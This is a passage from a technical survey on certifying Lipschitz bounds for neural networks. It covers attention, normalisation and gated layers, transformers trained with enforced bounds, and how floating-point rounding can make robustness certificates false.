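Bounding the difference f(x) − f(y) for pairs of inputs does not help either. For f(x) = x² on [0, 1], the line x lies above x² and the tangent y − 1/4 lies below y², so these relaxations give x² − y² ≤ (x − y) + 1/4. When x and y are equal, the true difference is 0 but the bound is still 1/4. Dividing the bound by the distance between x and y therefore gives a value that grows without limit as the two points approach each other.

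A Lipschitz bound has to come from the derivative. If a and b are two computed values with derivatives a′ and b′, then

(ab)′ = a′b + ab′, and (a/b)′ = a′/b − ab′/b².

For a ReLU or tanh, a method needs the computed values only to find the range of slopes. In the product and quotient rules, the values themselves multiply the derivatives, so the pass that bounds the Jacobian needs ranges, or preferably linear bounds, for a and b from the forward pass. For example, let g(x) = ab on [−1, 1], with a = ReLU(2x) and b = ReLU(x). Then a and a′ lie in [0, 2], and b and b′ lie in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for both a′b and ab′ and [0, 4] for their sum, so the certified bound is 4, which is exact.

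Quotients can loosen the bound much more, because the numerator and denominator often depend on each other. The function x/(1 + x) has slope 1/(1 + x)², which never exceeds 1 for x ≥ 0. The quotient rule gives this slope as 1/(1 + x) − x/(1 + x)². On [0, 3], interval arithmetic bounds the two terms by [1/4, 1] and [0, 3], so their difference lies in [−2.75, 1] and the certified bound is 2.75. Extending the domain to [0, 10] raises it to almost 10. Writing the same function as 1 − 1/(1 + x) leaves only one term in the derivative, and the bound is exactly 1 on both domains. Before certifying a network that divides, it therefore helps to look for a way to write the quotient with the input appearing only once.

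Linear bounds can recover some of the lost dependence without rewriting. Each term of the product rule, such as a′b, is a product of two computed values, so the four planes apply to it once a′ and b have ranges. The backward linear bounds of Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore extend to multiplication layers if the calculation also includes the forward values. For smooth operations, a user could write out the derivative as an ordinary network and give it to a tool that bounds outputs. ReLU needs an extra rule because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1.

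Existing software supports this step less broadly than it supports bounding outputs. According to auto_LiRPA's release notes, its bounds for computations containing Jacobians now cover more nonlinear operations, such as tanh and sigmoid. The announcement doesn't mention products or quotients of computed values. The library can bound a transformer's output but may not be able to bound the same transformer's Jacobian, so it helps to test the exact operations on a small case such as g, where the answer is known to be 4.

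## Attention, normalisation and gating layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, multiply and divide computed values in nearly every layer. A program can bound these operations one at a time, but proving a bound for the whole layer is often better because the values being multiplied and divided depend on each other.

### Softmax as one operation

Softmax turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into weights sᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/Σ exp(xⱼ). *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this map has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in every ℓp norm, although neither the exponential nor the division has a finite global constant on its own.

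The proof uses the Jacobian, which is diag(s) − ssᵀ. Row i has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. Since the weights sum to 1, the absolute values in the row add up to

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

This row sum gives the bound in the ℓ∞ norm. The matrix is symmetric, so the column sums give the same bound in ℓ1. In any other ℓp norm, a matrix's operator norm is at most the larger of its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ operator norms, so the bound of 1/2 also holds there.

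No Lipschitz constant smaller than 1/2 is valid for softmax. If two scores are equal and all the others are far lower, two weights are close to 1/2 and so is the norm of the Jacobian. With ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, Nair finds a pair of inputs whose difference quotient is about 0.49999995. He lists nine papers that use the looser value of 1. Another paper gives 1/4, which is too small, so a certificate that relies on it can be false. If a layer multiplies the scores by λ before the softmax, the constant becomes λ/2.

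Bounding each operation in softmax separately gives a much looser result. For two scores between −1 and 1, the quotient rule with interval arithmetic bounds the derivative of the first weight, s₁, with respect to its own score by 13.6. The derivative equals s₁(1 − s₁), which never exceeds 1/4. The interval bound grows exponentially as the range of scores widens.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite global constant

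Self-attention takes a sequence of n vectors, called tokens, and multiplies each by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is a weighted average of all the values. To find the weights in this average, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key, divides by the square root of the query's dimension and applies softmax. The layer therefore multiplies computed quantities together twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

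Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this layer has no finite global constant in any ℓp norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. Let Pᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, with scores a·xᵢxⱼ for some fixed a ≠ 0, and let the values be the tokens themselves. The output for token i is then the mean m of the tokens under the weights Pᵢⱼ. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is

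Pᵢᵢ + a·Var + a·xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − m),

where Var is the variance of the tokens under the same weights. At xᵢ = 0, all the scores are 0, so every weight is 1/n and the last term vanishes. What remains is 1/n plus a times the ordinary variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large.

With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, t and −t, the variance is 2t²/3, so the derivative for the first token is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. The derivative grows as t², even though softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, because the scores change at a rate proportional to t and the weights then multiply values of size t.

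This steepness is confined to a narrow region that random sampling could easily miss. With t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 puts nearly all its weight on the token at 100, and the derivative falls below 0.5. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't make the constant finite.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a distance. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

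exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√k),

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key and k is their length. The same matrix must compute the queries and the keys.

In the one-dimensional case, with weights Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), the derivative of token i's output with respect to xᵢ is Pᵢᵢ + 2·Var, where Var is the variance of the tokens under token i's weights. For the tokens 0, t and −t, the variance under the first token's weights is 2t²/(exp(t²) + 2). This variance never exceeds 0.47 for any t, because distant tokens get almost no weight.

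This argument depends on the shared matrix, which puts every token at distance 0 from itself, so a distant token can't get a comparable weight. Suppose instead that the query is x and the key is 2x, and that the tokens are t and 0. The first token's query is t, and the two keys are 2t and 0, both at distance t from it. Each token gets weight 1/2 however large t is. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − t², which is unbounded, so the constant is again infinite.

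With a shared matrix for each head h (one of several attention operations that run in parallel), the Euclidean bound is

√(n/k) · (4c + 1) · √(Σ ‖W_Q,h‖²‖W_V,h‖²) · ‖W_O‖,

where the sum runs over the heads, W_Q,h and W_V,h are the query and value matrices, and W_O combines the heads. The number c solves c·exp(c + 1) = n − 1 and bounds the variance in the argument above. It is 0.46 for three tokens, 2.6 for 100 and 4.4 for 1,000, so the bound grows slightly faster than √n. The bound applies to a layer that also multiplies each head's output by one more matrix, built from W_Q,h, which the proof needs.

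In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound grows only like log n. Kim and colleagues searched inputs of 100 to 1,000 one-dimensional tokens for large Jacobian norms, and the largest they found grew at about the same rate as the bound. The same search in the Euclidean norm also suggested growth like log n. The factor √n in the Euclidean bound may therefore be unnecessary, or the search may have missed the worst inputs.

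L2 attention lost little accuracy in tests on predicting text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention and 1.008 for L2 attention with a shared matrix. Dividing each L2 layer by its ℓ∞ bound, which limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, gave a loss of 1.029 but needed 16 layers to reach it, compared with 8 for dot-product attention. Dot-product models with more than 10 layers failed to train at this fixed rate, while both L2 versions trained with 18.

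### Attention on tokens of bounded length

Standard attention does have a finite constant if the tokens can't be arbitrarily long. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens of Euclidean length at most R, the constant of one head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by √k. If V and A both have norm 1, the bound for 100 tokens is 39 at R = 1 and about 3,500 at R = 10. For large R the bound grows with R², which is consistent with the three-token example.

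The factor √n comes from measuring the whole sequence with one Euclidean norm. If every token puts all its attention weight on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by 1, so the whole output moves a Euclidean distance of √n. Castin and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable. When V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². They checked that inputs to BERT and GPT-2 stay far below this limit.

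The formula uses n + 1 instead of 4n + 1 for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A bound for a layer with several heads is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

A second bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

With norms of 1 and R = 1, the second bound equals 29.6 and is smaller than the first for sequences of more than 58 tokens. At R = 2, the second bound is about 38,800, and the first is smaller for sequences of up to 7.7 million tokens.

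Neither formula uses the attention weights of a particular input. Luo and colleagues restate a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that does. Luo and colleagues give it as

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(Pᵢ) − PᵢPᵢᵀ‖),

where X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights and Pᵢ is its i-th row. The last factor is the norm of softmax's Jacobian, which is small when attention is concentrated. If each token gives 99 per cent of its weight to one token and 1 per cent to another, it is 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the worst case. Because the formula contains the weights at one input, it bounds the slope only at that input. A local certificate needs the formula's largest value over the region, so a program first has to find ranges for the attention weights.

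If nothing is known about the weights, this bound is weaker than the one from Castin and colleagues. Its worst case is √n + nR² when V and A have norm 1. For 100 tokens with R = 1, that is 110, compared with 39 for their bound.

Castin and colleagues also measured the slope of attention layers on real text, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly like the fourth root of the sequence length n. On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer sequences also contained token vectors with larger norms. These slopes were measured at individual inputs, so they show how attention typically behaves but don't certify a Lipschitz constant.

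### Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation

In most transformers, a normalisation layer before or after each attention layer limits the length of the tokens. Layer normalisation without learned scaling computes

y = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the D entries of the current token.

The normalisation's output has norm at most √D. For tokens with 768 entries, as in BERT, this gives R = 27.7. The bound of Castin and colleagues is then about 26,600 for 100 tokens when V and A have norm 1, and it holds for every input to the normalisation. To bound normalisation and attention together, we also need the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation.

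Let z = x − μ be the centred token. From the derivative that Kim and colleagues give, the Jacobian is

(1/√(σ² + ε)) · (C − zzᵀ/(D(σ² + ε))),

where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. We can read off how much it stretches each direction:

- Adding the same number to every entry changes nothing, so the factor is 0.
- Along z, the factor is ε/(σ² + ε)^(3/2), because making the token longer changes σ as well and the two effects nearly cancel.
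- In every direction perpendicular to both, the factor is 1/√(σ² + ε).

The last factor is the largest and grows as σ shrinks. At σ = 0, where all the token's entries are equal, the norm of the Jacobian is 1/√ε. The global Euclidean constant is therefore exactly 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Learned scaling multiplies this by at most the largest absolute scaling factor. If ε is 0, there is no finite constant.

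Layer normalisation can amplify a small change even in an input with only two entries. It maps (1, 1) to (0, 0) but (1.01, 1) to about (0.85, −0.85), so a change of 0.01 in the input moves the output by about 1.2.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Kim and colleagues derive a bound of roughly D/√ε, or 243,000 for D = 768, and describe it as loose. Converting the Euclidean constant gives a tighter bound of √D/√ε, or about 8,800.

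In a transformer with 12 layers and two normalisations per layer, the 24 constants of 316 together contribute a factor of 10⁶⁰ to a product bound. Such a product is sometimes tight. Two layer normalisations in a row compute z/√(σ²(1 + ε) + ε²), whose slope at σ = 0 is 1/ε, or 100,000, exactly the product of their two constants. But the slope is this large only if the entries of the token are almost identical, which is rare in practice.

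A local bound can exclude those tokens. The constant is at most 1 if an earlier step of the proof shows that σ is at least 1 throughout the region, and at most 10 if it shows that σ is at least 0.1. Another remedy is to leave out the division and only subtract the mean, which is an affine operation with constant 1 but no longer limits the length of the tokens.

RMS normalisation, which many recent language models use, doesn't subtract the mean:

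y = x/√(r² + ε), with r² the mean of the squared entries.

Its Jacobian has the same form, with x in place of z, r in place of σ and the identity in place of C. The Lipschitz constant is again 1/√ε, but the function is steepest at the zero vector instead of at every vector with equal entries.

Castin and colleagues write both normalisations without ε. They note that RMS normalisation followed by attention is the same as projecting each token onto the unit sphere and applying attention with different matrices, and they suggest using their bound with R = 1 for the combination. This needs a correction, because the projection x/‖x‖ has slope 1/‖x‖ and so no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. The bound holds on regions where the tokens stay outside the unit ball, since the projection's constant is at most 1 there. Elsewhere, the bound has to be multiplied by the projection's constant.

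Normalisation with ε gives attention a finite global Lipschitz constant. For a single head with 100 tokens of 768 entries each and matrices of norm 1, the product of the normalisation and attention constants is 316 · 26,600, or about 8.4 million.

### Gated layers

A gated layer multiplies one set of computed values by another, so that the first controls how much of the second passes through. Whether it has a finite constant depends on which factors are bounded. In this table, u and v are the two computed values, and U and V are bounds on their absolute values:

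| Gate | What needs a bound | Euclidean constant |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(u) · tanh(v) | nothing | 1 |
| sigmoid(u) · v | v | at most √(1 + V²/16) |
| Swish(u) · v | u and v | at most √(U² + 1.21V²) |

The second row follows from the gate's slopes, which are at most V/4 in u and 1 in v. In the third row, the slopes are at most 1.1·V in u and U in v, because Swish has slopes of up to 1.1 and |Swish(u)| ≤ |u|.

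SwiGLU, a gated layer in many recent language models, computes Swish(Wx) · (Vx) entry by entry, where W and V are weight matrices, and then applies a third matrix. If Wx and Vx both equal x, the product is close to x² for large positive x, so SwiGLU has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

Normalisation before the gating layer bounds both factors of its product. With 768 entries per token and W and V of norm 1, every entry of Wx and Vx is at most 27.7 in absolute value, so the gate's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.1 · 27.7 + 27.7 ≈ 58. Multiplying by the normalisation's constant of 316 gives about 18,400. The two worst cases can't happen together, because the normalisation is steepest where its output is zero, and the gate is flat there. But bounding the two layers jointly only halves the result.

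An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it uses the first two gates in the table to update a memory c and compute an output h:

c_new = f · c + i · g, and h = o · tanh(c_new).

Here f, i and o are sigmoids of the current input and the previous output, and g is a tanh of the same two inputs. Only f · c has an unbounded factor, the memory c, so a single step has no finite Lipschitz constant over all values of c.

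Over a sequence, though, each step adds at most 1 to the absolute value of the memory c, because f is below 1 and i · g lies between −1 and 1. An LSTM that starts with an empty memory therefore has |c| ≤ t after t steps, and its Lipschitz constant over any fixed number of steps is finite. The slope of f · c with respect to the input of the forget gate f can still reach t/4, so the bound grows with the length of the sequence. If f provably never exceeds 0.9, |c| stays below 10 for a sequence of any length.

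### Training transformers with an enforced bound

Because a standard transformer's certified constant is so large, some researchers have changed the architecture and limited the weights during training. LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only components with finite constants. Its attention divides each query and key by its norm, with a small ε to prevent division by zero, so the dot products stay between −1 and 1.

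This makes the attention layer's constant finite but still large. Nair tightens LipsFormer's bound by using the softmax constant of 1/2, but the leading term is still n²ντ‖W_K‖/√ε, where ν and τ are fixed scaling factors and W_K is the key matrix. With n = 100 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and all other factors equal to 1, this term is over 3 million. The layer must also normalise the values, because otherwise bounded attention weights would multiply unbounded values and the constant would be infinite. Nair's printed formula for the layer normalises only the queries and keys.

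*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) raises two further problems with LipsFormer. LipsFormer doesn't limit the weights during training, so nobody can choose the bound in advance. Its published code also sets ε to 0 when it normalises queries and keys, which may rule out any finite bound.

Their own transformers have no normalisation layers at all. They make these changes instead:

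- Each residual connection is a weighted average, ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)·block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, whereas x + block(x) could double the constant each time.
- Attention divides the dot products by the length of the query instead of its square root. Large and colleagues proved in 2024 that this version has a constant of at most 1 if the queries, keys and values have norm at most 1.
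- The activation is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- After every training step, the program reduces any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit.

The last step works best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm. With learning rate η, an update adds at most η to a matrix's norm, and weight decay of strength λ removes ηλ times the norm. These changes balance when the norm is 1/λ, so the matrix can't grow beyond that. Newhouse and colleagues also tried two other methods, dividing each matrix by its norm and shrinking only the singular values that are too large. Both gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the bound than weight decay.

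The method first finds how large the activations can get in each layer, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on their size. It then combines the blocks' constants layer by layer. The norm used is the largest root mean square (RMS) of any token's entries. In this norm, moving one token that all the others attend to moves the output by no more than the token itself, so the Euclidean norm's √n factor disappears.

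A three-layer model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted the next token with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger, unconstrained model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the larger model may not have been tuned carefully.

The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters, trained on text from the internet:

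| Model | Limit on weight norms | Certified bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | infinite | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

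Matching the baseline's accuracy required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With a bound that large, no margin between two scores would give a useful certified radius. The bound jumps from 10 to 10¹¹⁰ because the residual averages and attention layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 only while the activations have norm at most 1. Once the weights can be larger, every layer multiplies the bound.

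The true constants of these models are unknown and may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues combine the layers' constants with the product and addition rules, and leave tighter methods to future work. They cite the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. This is weak evidence about the constant, because a function with small values can still have a steep slope.

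Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in individual scores, because an RMS change of 1 across 50,000 scores could be a change of 224 in a single score. The bound also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores of the most accurate model by 10²⁶³ would reduce its bound to 10 without changing any prediction, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor, so every certified radius would stay the same. The loss is harder to manipulate by rescaling, because it rises when the scores are too close together. Limiting the bound to 10 raised the loss from 3.28 to 5.05.

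## From exact arithmetic to the running program

The proofs so far treat every weight, input and output as a real number. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the network that runs is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The program that computes the certificate usually rounds too, and either source of error can make the certificate false.

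### How rounding breaks a proved constant

Float32, a common number format, stores 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and 2²⁵, it contains only the even whole numbers. Consider the function

h(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴.

In real arithmetic, the function h(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, the sum for x = 1 falls halfway between the neighbouring float32 numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴, so h returns 0. For the next float32 number after 1, which is 1 + 2⁻²³, the sum is just past halfway and rounds up to 2²⁴ + 2, so h returns 2. The two inputs differ by about 0.00000012 and the outputs by 2, a ratio of about 17 million.

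Increasing the Lipschitz constant is not a practical way to account for rounding error. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the ratio of output difference to input distance can grow as the inputs get closer. Float32 contains finitely many numbers, so some finite constant does cover every pair of inputs, but it is far too large to be useful.

The usual repair is to add an error term. If rounding moves the output by at most E at every input in a region, then the outputs for x and y differ by at most

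L‖x − y‖ + 2E.

For h on [0, 2], E is 1. The bound for the two inputs above is therefore 2.00000012, just above the actual difference.

Float32 computes the running example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), without rounding, because doubling x changes only its exponent and 2x − x is x. But if 2x exceeds the largest float32 number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the computer replaces it with infinity, and no finite error term covers the result. An error term is therefore valid only with a proof that no value overflows.

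### A certifier with machine-checked code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, remove rounding from the certifier's own calculation. They wrote their program in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets a stated specification. The program computes margin certificates in Euclidean distance for dense ReLU networks without biases, using the product bound and the differences between rows of the last matrix.

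Dafny checks the code that computes the norms and makes the final comparison. The specification states that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of an input that produced this output gets the same class.

Tobler and colleagues bound the norms with Gram iteration, because power iteration approaches a norm from below. The program uses exact fractions, which would become very long after repeated squaring, so at each step it cuts the entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the norm of the part removed. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The new guess is never below √x. Starting from 2, the method gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422 for √2.

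Tobler and colleagues also found three errors in an unverified certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021:

- Its power iteration added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made the norms of layers with small weights too low.
- Its comparison certified every output whose scores were all equal.
- Rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights into zero.

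To show the effect of the first error, they rescaled an MNIST network so that one layer had very small weights. The old certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The verified program gives almost the same results as the unverified one on ordinary networks. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74 per cent of test outputs at a radius of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than with the unverified program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying each output takes about 8 milliseconds.

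The proof still relies on three standard facts that Tobler and colleagues give Dafny as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the identity ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖², and that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. A user must also trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. The largest gap is that the specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating point.

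### False certificates from a correct certifier

A Lipschitz bound is usually larger than the true constant, but Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this slack doesn't always absorb the network's rounding errors. He searched for pairs of inputs where the verified certifier guarantees the same class but the float32 network gives different classes.

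Murray found 30 such pairs for each of the three networks from the 2025 paper, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. In float16, which has only 11 significant binary digits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. He then searched at the radii people use in practice, starting from ordinary test images and allowing only 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificates for the three networks.

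The result changes if someone has tampered with the weights. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much as h adds and subtracts 2²⁴. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, but in float32 the large values cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction.

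The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples to 24 of them. He also refuted 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 (7.9 per cent) for CIFAR-10. His search can miss counterexamples, so the true number of false certificates may be higher for each dataset.

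### An error term for the whole network

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores. He assumes that each basic operation returns its exact result times 1 + δ, plus a tiny absolute error for products close to zero. The size of δ is at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. For a dot product of n terms, the errors add up to at most

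γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the absolute values of the terms, plus the tiny absolute errors. With 784 terms, γ is about 0.00005 in float32 and 0.47 in float16.

The errors then pass from layer to layer. Let r bound the length of a ReLU layer's exact input, and let D bound the rounding error already in that input. Leaving out small terms for biases and near-zero products, the error after the layer is at most

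(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r,

where κ is slightly larger than γ and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first part is the old error, stretched by the layer, and the second is the new rounding error. If ‖|W|‖ and r are both 10 and the layer has 784 inputs, the new error in float32 is at most about 0.005.

These formulas hold only without overflow, so the method checks each layer for it before using them. The floating-point input to a layer has length at most r + D. Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of W gives an upper bound on the sum of absolute products in any dot product. That bound, enlarged for rounding and added to the largest bias, must stay below the largest number in the format. The largest weight times r + D must also stay below that number. All the float32 networks that Murray tested passed these checks easily.

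The final condition for certifying an input x at radius ε is

margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz bound compares two real-arithmetic margins, while the network computes two rounded ones.

The theory covers affine layers followed by one-variable activations that map 0 to 0, have a finite Lipschitz constant and involve no rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh qualify, but tanh and sigmoid do not. MaxMin only compares and moves values, so it involves no rounding, but the theory would have to be extended to cover activations that act on groups of values. Murray expects zero-padded convolutions to fit already, and residual connections and separate batch normalisation to need one more error term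 each. The theory does not cover layers that multiply or divide computed values. His program handles only dense ReLU networks.

This table gives certified accuracy in per cent for float32 networks:

| Data | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the error term | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
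| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

For the last column, the program also runs each input in float64, which stores 53 significant binary digits. It measures the rounding error at that input and the lengths of the hidden vectors, which are often much smaller than the worst-case bounds. The resulting certificate still covers the whole ball around the input.

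The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certified accuracy without these measurements. Murray attributes this to the task, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the error term relative to Lε is 14 times as large for CIFAR-10 as for EMNIST, while the ratio of norm to radius is only 6 times as large. CIFAR-10 images also have about four times as many values, which makes the first layer's dot products longer.

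Switching to float64 removes the loss, but the method certifies nothing in float16. For a CIFAR-10 network in float16, the bound on the relative error of a first-layer dot product is about 350 per cent.

Murray also compared his method with GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and widens every product to allow for rounding. In its float32 setting, GPUPoly reached a certified accuracy of 90.46 per cent on MNIST but at most 0.02 per cent on the other four image networks, even though its task was easier, because it had to certify only boxes that lay inside the balls used for Murray's method. A version that Murray modified to use float64 internally, and to allow for less rounding than it should, did better but reached only 3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

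Unlike the 2025 certifier, Murray's program has not been formally verified. He proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, taking standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms, but wrote the certifier in Python. He used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of how he produced them, but a user has to trust the Python code. In return, the norm calculation for CIFAR-10 takes 20 seconds instead of 19 hours, because the program runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proved bound on the rounding error.

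### Checking a semidefinite solver's answer

LipSDP certifies √ρ only if its multipliers are non-negative and its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A solver works in floating point and stops when its answer is close enough, so the matrix it returns may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Minimising ρ makes this likely, because at the minimum the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) describes the same difficulty in a geometry problem and notes that an ordinary floating-point check cannot rule out a negative eigenvalue.

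For the running example with multipliers 1 and 2, the matrix is

```
[  ρ   −2   −2 ]
[ −2    1    1 ]
[ −2    1    3 ]
```

Gaussian elimination that starts with the second row, then takes the third and then the first, gives the pivots 1, 2 and ρ − 4. A symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when all its pivots are positive. If a solver returns ρ = 3.999999, the last pivot is −0.000001, so the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and the theorem doesn't apply. The claimed bound, 1.99999975, happens to be true for the running example, whose constant is 1. But it is false for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 5), which has the same weights, and so the same matrix, but a constant of 2.

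Raising ρ to 4.0001 makes the last pivot positive and increases the bound only to 2.000025. The check must then prove that the pivots are positive despite its own rounding errors. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) rebuilds the matrix and computes its pivots in interval arithmetic. An appendix to *Simulating the quantum switch with quantum circuits is computationally hard* (2024) describes a faster check in ordinary floating point that accounts for every possible rounding error. Checks with limited precision can confirm that a matrix is positive definite only if its eigenvalues are far enough above zero, so it helps to raise ρ first. Researchers developed these checks for other problems, but LipSDP's matrix needs the same test.

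The matrix still needs to be checked when the solver is formally verified. The proofs in *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) assume exact arithmetic, and its test for positive eigenvalues is subject to numerical errors in floating point. For LipSDP-Network, checking the matrix is not enough, because that variant's matrix condition doesn't imply a Lipschitz bound even in exact arithmetic.

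### The same weights on different machines

Rounding also depends on where the network runs, because processors and software libraries add the terms of a dot product in different orders. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. Changing the order can change the result. In float64, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in real arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. Even interval arithmetic with careful rounding can fail if it adds the terms in a different order from the deployed network. Interval arithmetic is reliable if the deployed network always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule.

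Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour changes with the numerical precision or the order of additions. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed the change in at least some of these networks. Because the networks were designed to cause such failures, the experiment doesn't show how often the failures occur in ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard had already found false results from two verifiers that ignored rounding in the network.

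Murray's error bound deals with part of this problem because it holds for every order of addition, although his Rocq proof covers only one order. The bound still assumes a particular number format and rounding rule. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, which requires a slightly larger error term that Murray derived by hand. He leaves fused operations, which combine several steps into one, and low-precision accelerators to future work.
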